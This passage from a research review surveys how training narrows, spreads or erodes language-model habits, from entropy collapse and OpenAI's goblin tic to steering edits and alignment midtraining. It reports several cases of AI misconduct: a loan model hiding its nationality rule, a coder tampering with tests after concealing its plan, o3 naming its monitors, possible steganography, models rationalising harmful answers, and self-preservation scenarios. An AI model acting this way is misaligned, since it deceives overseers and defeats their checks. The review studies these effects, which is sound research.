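Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on TinyGSM alone and tracked small habits in the programs it wrote. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly copied the question into the note at the top of the program, left out other comments, and settled on one type of quotation mark after mixing two. The type of quotation mark cannot affect whether a program computes the right answer, so training made a neutral habit more uniform. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit spread by chance or because it accompanied something useful.

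### Entropy loss as a feedback loop

Narrowing can reinforce itself. A model's most likely answers are often its most successful ones, so training makes them more likely still, and they get a larger share of the credit in the next round. Petrenko and colleagues show that entropy falls when advantage and log-probability rise together, and increases when training rewards unlikely choices. In their experiments, GRPO removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy. A method that updated only once on each batch of answers removed considerably less, because repeated updates on the same answers amplify the effect.

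The loop can start from chance alone. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct ones that earned the same reward. In 832 of 900 runs, one group became so rare that its expected number of samples per update fell below one. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The simulations included a KL penalty that in theory would have preserved the original proportions of the two groups, but at the strengths tested it did not overcome the sampling noise.

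Experiments with language models have given mixed results on how much this penalty helps. Zhao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty preserved some of the losing formats and kept pass@64 stable, while accuracy on single attempts was similar. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

Several methods from 2026 interrupt the loop more directly. Petrenko and colleagues' REPO reduces the credit for tokens that the model already finds likely and increases it for unlikely ones. It doubles this correction whenever entropy is below its starting level and halves it whenever entropy is above. Their other method, ADAPO, adjusts the limit on how much a token's probability can rise in one update. Both kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modified. For one algorithm and task, correcting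 the rounding of log-probabilities and switching to a more precise 16-bit format made entropy rise rapidly instead of collapsing.

To preserve variety, Li and colleagues sample 128 solutions to each problem from the original model before training and store a varied selection of the correct ones. If a stored solution later becomes less likely than it was originally, their method trains the model on it. For a model with half a billion parameters, average pass@1 was 24.9%, about the same as with GRPO, and average pass@8 was 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO. A similar replay method in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* increased both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions.

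These results show that the amount of narrowing depends on the training recipe. The modified methods kept more variety and scored as well or better, so much of the variety that the unmodified methods removed wasn't lowering reward.

### Why reinforcement learning may change little else

Reinforcement learning can make a model repetitive on the tasks it trains on but leave its other abilities largely intact. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written example answers. They used each method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, under dozens of settings, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on the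 unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. When supervised fine-tuning achieved comparable improvements, those scores fell substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across runs in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights were much weaker predictors.

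The decisive difference was whether the model learned from its own outputs, known as on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, which varied in where the answers came from and whether wrong answers counted against the model. The two that used the model's own answers changed it less and caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalised mistakes. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose its labels to keep the model as close as possible to the original.

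RL's Razor is their name for the tendency of on-policy reinforcement learning to favour the solutions to a new task that are nearest to the original model. They prove a version of this for a finite set of answers and a reward of 0 or 1. The proof also assumes that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available, and that certain regularity conditions hold.

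A model can stay close to the original while its behaviour narrows, as the earlier coding example shows. That model's answers are plain and correct with probability 0.4, joking and correct with probability 0.1, and otherwise wrong. The table shows three ways it could become always correct, with the KL divergence of each from the original model.

| Final behaviour | Plain | Joking | KL divergence |
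|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original proportions | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Always plain | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always joking | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

The nearest solution keeps the original ratio of four plain answers to one with a joke. The proof reaches it through exact steps, but real updates are partial and noisy, and ordinary softmax updates tend to make the more common answer even more common. Training may therefore end up nearer the second row, where the jokes are gone. Even then, the model has moved much less than if it had copied examples in which every answer contained a joke.

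*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a related explanation of why copying examples damages earlier learning more than reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the style of the examples as well as their content. In a simplified mathematical model, fitting that style disrupts earlier learning even if every example is correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this disruption in the same mathematical model, given exact updates and equal starting probabilities, because a reward for correctness does not depend on style.

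Distance from the original model does not fully explain forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two methods moved a model's outputs by almost the same amount, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance with one and 95% with the other. A reinforcement learning run moved the outputs about as far and caused hardly any forgetting, but it improved the new skill only slightly, from 44.8% to 47.2%. Shenfeld and colleagues note that nobody has explained how larger shifts disrupt earlier knowledge, and that the relationship between shift size and forgetting may differ in the largest models.

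### When the model's language drifts

Reinforcement learning can also move a model a long way from its starting point in something that the reward doesn't measure. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and graders often score only the answer. Some models' chains of thought have developed odd vocabulary and grammar, occasionally to the point that people cannot follow them. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's language drift as

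LD(π) = E[KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

where P gives the probabilities with which people would write each combination of reasoning and answer to prompt x, π gives the model's probabilities, and E averages over prompts.

Reinforcement learning can provably produce any amount of drift without losing reward, while drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. Intuitively, a reward for the answer doesn't directly constrain the reasoning, but a model that must reproduce written reasoning can't move arbitrarily far from it.

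The proof assumes that vocabulary and text length are finite, that people and models give every possible text nonzero probability, and that reward depends only on the final answer. It also treats any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls as a training run, even if a policy gradient would never produce that sequence. The theorem therefore shows which outcomes are compatible with the reward but doesn't establish which ones training tends to produce.

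According to another theorem, any limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. To maximise reward, a model must put all its probability on the most likely answer to each prompt. People sometimes give other answers, so drift, as defined, grows without limit as the model becomes more certain. Suppose people give a certain wrong answer 10% of the time and the model gives it once in a million attempts. That answer alone adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001), or about 1.15, to the drift, even if the reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the effect can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. The theorem doesn't establish that higher reward requires unreadable reasoning, and they have not yet tested it experimentally.

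They measured drift in three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training each on school mathematics with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds. Because nobody can calculate the human distribution, they tested how easily other models could follow the reasoning. Three of these other models saw the beginning of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even when the two trained versions had similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

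Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen already reached the right answer about 61% of the time, though it often went on to write new questions, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 79%. Llama went from about 8% to 23%, and Gemma from 3% to 12%. Their explanation fits RL's Razor, since a model that can already solve a task has a solution close to where it starts, while one that needs new behaviour may have to move further. But three models and one dataset are too few to rule out other differences between the models as the cause. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so models trained from the same start on the same problems became worse at following each other's reasoning, as would be expected if the reward left the wording free to vary.

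### Less variety on a task, and dispositions elsewhere

A model can lose variety on a task without losing unrelated dispositions, which measures of that variety don't capture. Suppose training on short Python exercises leads the coding model to write every sorting function the same way. Its entropy on those exercises falls, and its pass@k may fall too. Whether it would still joke in a birthday program depends on how the same updates affect a prompt that training never included. If the updates mostly changed its response to short exercises, the joking may survive. The model could also stop joking everywhere with no change in pass@k, since the checker ignores comments.

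Narrowing sometimes spreads to other tasks. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics and then on operating simulated apps, or in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly because they no longer explored enough, while models trained with entropy-preserving methods did much better. Training can also change behaviour on prompts it never includes. For example, Barzdukas and colleagues' model learned to refuse questions that were not in its training.

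The benchmarks in *RL's Razor* mainly provide evidence against a general loss of skills. They don't test whether a model keeps its sense of humour or its favourite phrases, and it could lose either while still answering knowledge questions correctly. To find out whether such a habit survives, researchers would have to measure it before and after training, including in situations unlike the training tasks.

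## Habits that persist or spread without being useful

Few experiments track a harmless habit throughout training, but developers and users have noticed several in finished models. A habit that looks pointless may still have earned reward, because a grader favoured it by mistake or because it earned reward in one setting and then spread to others. It is therefore hard to establish that a habit has lasted without reward, since that would require that no grader favoured it in any setting.

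### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4.

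Most mentions of goblins came in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times as high as elsewhere. The instructions explained part of this. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. In the notation used earlier, Δ was positive, although nobody had intended it to be.

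OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. This would happen if updates raised the log-odds of a rare word equally in both settings, which they might do if the same weights produced the word in both.

The goblins are therefore a case of reward generalising too widely rather than a habit surviving without reward. Training did not directly reward them outside the Nerdy setting, but reward inside it made them more common everywhere. The evidence is correlational, since OpenAI compared outputs and tracked rates but did not describe a second training run without the reward.

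The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which would make a model that already mentions goblins even more likely to do so. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

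OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4's traffic fell. The drop shows how many of the mentions came from that one setting, but not whether further training can remove the habit. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

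OpenAI resorted to a written instruction for its coding tool, Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction like this can suppress the words but leaves the weights unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

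How often the habit appears also depends on the context. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes an attempt of about an hour to get OpenAI's models to say "goblin" in simple one-message chats. The attempt failed, but traffic from LM Arena, a site where people compare models, did show the habit.

### From scored stories to unscored reasoning

A habit can also appear in a part of the output that the grader doesn't score. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. The reward came from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which stories people prefer, which scored only the finished story and not the reasoning before it. After 200 updates, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward kept rising,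 but the score on a separate writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

The prompts came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum. On prompts held back from training, the share of reasoning traces that mentioned it grew from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns rewarded in the answer may transfer to the reasoning, because the model has its reasoning in context when it writes the answer. They did not test this explanation.

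The reward model never scored the mentions of the forum, but they may still have helped to earn reward. Naming the forum may have led the model to write the kind of story that the forum's readers like, and the reward for the story would then have reinforced the mention too. Or the mentions may have had no effect and spread through shared weights or sampling noise. Researchers could test this by deleting the forum's name from the reasoning, having the model write the story again, and comparing the scores.

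In the same study, such habits were hard to remove one at a time. In a second task, where the model acted as a counsellor, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The researchers then repeated the training while a second language model looked for such patterns every five updates and wrote penalties for them. "Okay" spread just as before until a penalty covered it. Other penalties removed rarer habits within a few updates, but the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end. Some habits that seemed to be gone may only have become rare. The researchers dropped a penalty once a batch of 512 replies contained no violation, and a habit that occurs in one reply in a thousand would be absent from a batch that size about 60% of the time.

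They also tried to correct the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without the known habits. Training with the corrected reward model produced mostly different habits, and quality again fell while the reward rose.

### Reasoning that the answer may not need

In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning in a simpler setting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to approve or reject fictional loan applications, and rewarded it for following a hidden rule to approve every Canadian and reject every American. The model had to write out its reasoning before its recommendation. It earned a smaller reward for using the right format, but the content of its reasoning didn't affect the reward. It learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new applications.

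Yet the model never gave nationality as a reason, citing other grounds instead. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and mostly where the model restated the application. In one test, two applicants differed only in nationality, and each spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model described this shortfall as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of high risk for the American.

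*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that much of this text is a leftover of training, like a vestigial organ. At the author's request, Arditi tested the trained model without its reasoning by making every response start with the recommendation. The model followed the rule in 73.6% of cases under the original instructions, which asked for reasoning, and in 81.3% when the instructions asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model could often apply the rule without writing anything first, although it had never done so in training.

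The post's author attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format, which the model had not met in training. The higher score with matching instructions fits this explanation. But the drop could also mean that the reasoning influenced the model's recommendations. An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues supports that possibility. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning unchanged, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model usually followed the reasoning even when the rule now required the opposite answer.

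Together the two tests suggest that nationality influenced the recommendation in two ways. Normally it biased the reasoning, and the recommendation followed from that reasoning. Without any reasoning, the model could still usually get from nationality to the right answer, so the written reasoning was unnecessary in most cases, even though it affected the recommendation when present.

The post explains the text's survival as a race between explicit and implicit reasoning. Early in training, text that leads to correct answers earns more reward, so it becomes more common. If the model later learns to find the answer without that text, the text no longer affects the reward (Δ is zero), and training has no systematic tendency to remove it. In the loan experiment, the format reward also encouraged the model to keep writing something in the space for reasoning.

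Arditi and colleagues found some evidence for the first part of this account when they tried other hidden rules. Training tended to make the model use an attribute in its reasoning more if it had usually been right when it used that attribute before training, and less if it had usually been wrong. For example, if the rule is to approve only people who spend more than they earn, a model that discusses income will probably reject them, so it does better if it plays income down or focuses on something irrelevant, such as an applicant's master's degree. The changes in how much the model used each attribute were small, and the researchers describe this part of their work as especially preliminary.

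A commenter on the post guessed that training would remove most useless reasoning if developers penalised length aggressively, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on the kind of input it had trained on. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably solve the problem, and expected the loan model to end up writing no reasoning.

The author objected to the penalty because of its side effects. It might encourage steganography, in which a model hides information in innocent-looking text, because this packs more reasoning into fewer words. It would also remove text that gives researchers unreliable but possibly useful clues about what the model used to consider.

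Neither of them ran the experiment, but they largely agree about the mechanism. A length penalty lowers the reward for text that would otherwise not affect it. The condition about familiar input matters less in the loan experiment because the model wrote its redundant reasoning for ordinary applications like those in its training. Only the test that removed the reasoning used an unfamiliar format.

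The post also discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. When OpenAI penalised the model for stating this plan, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the problem and then tampered with the tests anyway. The author speculates that the attempt was left over from a stage when the model did try to solve such problems.

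### Odd words in reasoning traces

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model includes strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". This example comes from the discussion under *the unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about reasoning traces. One participant suspected that outsiders were seeing only the strangest one in a thousand examples. Others pointed to published counts in which o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text, and the participant conceded that the odd words were very common. People who have studied these words disagree about where they come from and whether they help.

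The main evidence that illegible passages help comes from a 2025 study by Jose, which Sullivan and Koller summarise. When Jose removed these passages from the reasoning of several models, the models performed considerably worse. But removing them also leaves a model with reasoning unlike anything in its training, the same problem as in the loan experiment. A better test would replace each passage with plain English of the same meaning, though it may not be possible to work out what the passages mean.

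One participant in the discussion, who wrote *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, considers the words an accident. On this view, o3's writing changed gradually because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person, and a model trying to be efficient would not repeat a word several times in a row. Another participant blames flaws in the training setup and thinks better methods would have made the reasoning clearer and more effective.

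A third participant, who had worked on published research into o3's reasoning, attributes the repeated strings almost entirely to safety training. OpenAI did this after capabilities training, and it included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning itself. If that is right, the strangest text is a side effect of training directly on the reasoning, rather than a result of the reasoning going ungraded.

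But safety training cannot explain all of o3's unusual language. OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined a stretch of o3's capabilities training before any safety training. Over this period, the model used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly applied them to whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. These words were harder to spot than the repeated strings because each looks normal in a sentence.

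A model may well benefit from having a word for whatever is scoring it, but that doesn't make "watchers" more useful than "grader". If the two labels work equally well, the choice between them is neutral, like the choice of quotation mark in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and chance or an early lead could settle it.

It is also unclear how typical o3 is. One participant in the discussion had read the reasoning of many developers' models, some more capable than o3, and found nothing comparably strange outside OpenAI. The researcher who blames safety training for the repeated strings replied that the other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. The first participant objected that this makes the theory untestable, because strange reasoning is counted as evidence for it while readable reasoning is attributed to undisclosed training. Developers seldom disclose enough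 about their training to settle the question.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's reasoning switched between English and Chinese. Sullivan and Koller note that a penalty on language mixing made the text more readable but worsened performance. The mixing may have helped the model, or the penalty may have interfered with learning.

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentence, but they were more frequent when the model got stuck in loops. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes reasoning that is denser than in earlier models and full of jargon, with rare passages that are almost completely illegible.

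Some of this compression may have earned reward. The researcher who studied o3 suspects that length penalties, which developers commonly use, make models abbreviate. If so, using these penalties to reduce redundant reasoning could make the remaining reasoning harder to read.

### How one model's habits reach the next

Developers train new models partly on synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes a common method in which a company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the reasoning or answers from successful attempts, and adds them to the next model's training data. The company selects this text for success, but it also contains the current model's habits.

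Unlike policy gradient training, supervised fine-tuning on this text does push the new model towards neutral habits, such as a joke that contributed nothing.

Selection for success can make the joke more common in the data. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the model joked more on the easy ones, and jokes had no effect on success. They appeared in 22.5% of all answers but in 36.5% of successful ones, because most successes were on easy tasks. A new model that learned the pattern exactly would joke as often as its predecessor on each kind of task, but one that learned only the overall frequency would joke more often overall.

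Such inheritance may explain why later OpenAI models share some of o3's vocabulary. A participant in the discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours* guessed that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models largely on o3's reasoning. Another found this plausible but asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the strange text first. Perhaps nearly all of o3's transcripts contained some of it, leaving no clean set to keep. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this.

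Filtering can also fail because of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. For example, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too.

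The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love an animal and had it paraphrase texts without changing their meaning. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the texts expressed dislike of the animal, so a filter based only on content would have had nothing to remove.

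Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, conclude that the signal depends on the structure of the weights. When they added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, the transfer became stronger by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They also found a possible way to detect the signal. In some experiments, they gave the teacher its trait by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. The weight changes that training on the teacher's data would cause correlated with that vector.

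It is unclear how much this matters for commercial models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Developers who update all the weights may therefore see a weaker effect. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose which method the service uses. In all these experiments, researchers also gave the teacher a strong trait on purpose, and an accidental habit might be weaker.

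Forethought adds that models may learn habits from what people write about them online, though later training could weaken this effect. It expects narrow, easily noticed habits to be simple to correct, because a developer can write training data against them, and broad attitudes to be harder to change from one model to the next. The goblin habit was narrow and easy to notice, but OpenAI found its cause only after it had started training the next model.

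## What happens to installed dispositions under later training

OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal only after the habit had spread. A more direct way to study persistence is to install a disposition on purpose, train the model on something else, and measure what is left. The later training can contradict the disposition by rewarding or demonstrating the opposite behaviour, support it, or be unrelated to it. These categories overlap in practice, because a large dataset on unrelated subjects may include a few examples that contradict the disposition, and a few can be enough to affect it.

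### Steering built into the weights

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Researchers compare that activity on prompts that elicit a behaviour and prompts that don't, and treat the average difference as a direction, d, that represents the behaviour. Suppressing activity along d weakens the behaviour, and amplifying it has the opposite effect. To make the change permanent, they edit the weight matrices W that write to the model's internal activity:

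W′ = W − a·ddᵀW

Here d has length 1 and a sets the strength of the edit. At a = 1, the edited matrices' outputs have no component along d. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the behaviour.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made such edits to five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and another shortened their answers. The researchers then trained the edited models further with either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores the answers. The table shows averages over the five models.

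| | Before the edit | After the edit | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, which contradicted the first edit. The same fine-tuning hardly changed how often unedited models refused, so it mainly reversed the edit's effect. RLHF also worked against the edit, because the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, but it provided no written refusals to copy. A model that refuses only 6% of the time seldom produces a refusal that the reward can reinforce, which may be why RLHF changed so little. RL's Razor, the tendency of reinforcement learning to stay near the starting model, would also predict little change. However, the two kinds of training used different data and settings, and Glass and colleagues warn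 against attributing the difference to the method.

An earlier workshop version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, concluded that steering persists when the training data doesn't contradict it. Few fine-tuning examples favoured long answers, so by that account brevity should have persisted. It did in three models, but one lost about 70% of the effect and another lost all of it. The researchers also didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, so the evidence linking contradiction to fading comes from comparing two behaviours that differ in other ways.

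### Removal and masking

Fine-tuning restored the refusals without undoing the edit. On average across all runs, the weights regained only 0.4% of the strength they had lost along d. Fine-tuning changed the weights about three times as much along d as along a random direction, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the ones that would have reversed the edit. The models must have learned to refuse through some other mechanism, which the researchers did not identify.

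Training removes a disposition if it destroys whatever in the weights produced the behaviour. It masks a disposition if that cause remains but something else now overrides it. The model behaves the same way in both cases wherever the override works. Elsewhere, a masked disposition can reappear, and a little further training may bring it back everywhere. For example, if the coding model has only learned to be serious in professional code, its jokes may return in the birthday program, whereas no ordinary request will bring them back if training has removed them.

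By this standard, the edit probably masked refusal, since the models recovered it from very few examples. It is less clear what fine-tuning did to the new tendency to comply. The edit is still in the weights, but that does not prove that the tendency is still there and could return. Glass and colleagues suspect that refusal no longer depends on d, in which case the edit does nothing. They could test this by steering the fine-tuned models along d again, but have not done so.

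### A motive that 164 examples overturned

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) installed motives by midtraining models on documents instead of editing their weights directly. Midtraining continues pretraining on selected text before the model learns to chat. The documents described a fictional world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. In one version the clerks follow a seven-clause charter, and in the other they choose the cheapest crews.

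The researchers next fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, then tested it on assignments where the two conflicted. A 110-billion-parameter model that had read 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and its counterpart chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%.

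The replaced examples made up only 2% of the data, but the other 98% fitted both motives, so every example that distinguished the motives favoured the new one. A habit may be similarly fragile if ordinary training never distinguishes it from an alternative, because nothing in the data would counteract the first examples that favour the alternative.

In conversation, the charter model changed very little. Its answers still showed knowledge of the clauses and still stated a preference for following rules over making a profit. But its choices had become sensitive to price, and it abandoned the charter more often as the charter's crew became more expensive. Neither its knowledge nor its stated preference reliably determined what it did, so asking a model about a disposition is a poor test of whether training has removed it.

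### Reward for breaking the rules

In these experiments, later training used examples to contradict the installed dispositions. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reward instead. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six listed cheeses. The training combined documents, example answers and reinforcement learning in which an AI judge scored obedience to the constitution.

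The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. By 120 steps the gap had nearly closed. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. A model that had never learned the rule against harm was about as slow to change, so the delay did not come from that rule.

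The installed character still affected the models' reasoning. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules did not apply, for instance because a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b. Reminding the character-trained models of their constitution did not bring their refusals back to the earlier level, which suggests that they had not merely lost sight of it.

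In a separate experiment, models were rewarded for passing coding tasks, which they could do by cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat there too, but on written tasks unlike the training tasks, they cheated only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. Training that contradicted the disposition in one kind of situation therefore left part of it intact in another.

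The cheese preference is the closest match in these experiments to the coding model's jokes, because it had no bearing on whether the model solved a coding task. It mostly survived later training, but the preference for America often eroded, even when the later reward did not oppose the constitution. Evidently, the same training can affect neutral dispositions differently, as we would expect if shared weights or chance determine which ones persist. The study covers one model, with a single character-training run for each version of the constitution, so it can't show which explanation is right.

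Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, also found that a disposition can survive later training better outside the area that training targets. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models to give bad medical advice. One had previously undergone reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution, and the other had undergone no reinforcement learning. Both became much worse on a health benchmark, losing 0.31 and 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On a general test for misaligned answers, the model with the trained traits lost only 0.08 points, while the other lost 0.36. Because the second model had no reinforcement learning, the researchers can't rule out that any long run of it would have had the same protective effect.

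### When later training ignores the disposition

A reward that doesn't depend on a behaviour doesn't directly encourage or discourage it. Supervised fine-tuning on unrelated subjects can still discourage the behaviour, because the model learns to imitate the answers it is trained on. For example, a model trained on answers without jokes learns not to joke.

Much of the recent work on this question goes back to *Alignment Pretraining*, which Tice, Radmard and colleagues published in January 2026. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data in which about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. On questions that offered an aligned and a misaligned action, a model trained without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained with documents about well-behaved AIs.

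The researchers then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model without synthetic documents now chose misaligned actions 34% of the time, while the one with the aligned documents still did so only 9% of the time. The later training included safety examples, but most were about users misusing models, not the misconduct by AIs that the questions tested. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the initial rate to 51%, but after the later training that model behaved better than the one without synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

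OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three versions of a model the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, one on the same number about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. All three then underwent fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

The three versions still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but the gaps were smaller. The aligned and misaligned documents led to similar results on five of seven tests of chat behaviour, and on one of the other two the misaligned documents produced the better model. The three versions' average scores did not differ significantly on tasks where the model acted as an agent. With either set of documents, the model did at least as well on every chat test as the version without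 them. OpenAI suggests this may be because reading about alignment in any form made the subject more salient.

These results do not quite show that reasoning training erased a disposition, because the lack of a difference on agent tasks could also mean that the documents never affected behaviour there. The remaining gaps were on multiple-choice questions like those that had inspired the documents, so how closely a test resembled the original material mattered as well as later training.

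de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, measured the erosion itself, which they call wash-out. They used two published versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer in the light of a philosophy of impermanence. This training was meant to make the model less inclined to protect itself, and in fictional scenarios it did reduce how often the model let someone die or copied itself to another computer. One version had learned from example answers alone. The other had first read documents about the philosophy.

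Both versions were then fine-tuned further on Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic questions. At the worst point, the version trained on answers alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, compared with 39% for the version also trained on the documents. Each figure comes from a single run. Training a model to imitate its ordinary answers may move it back towards its ordinary habits in general, even though the new data contained no arguments against the philosophy.

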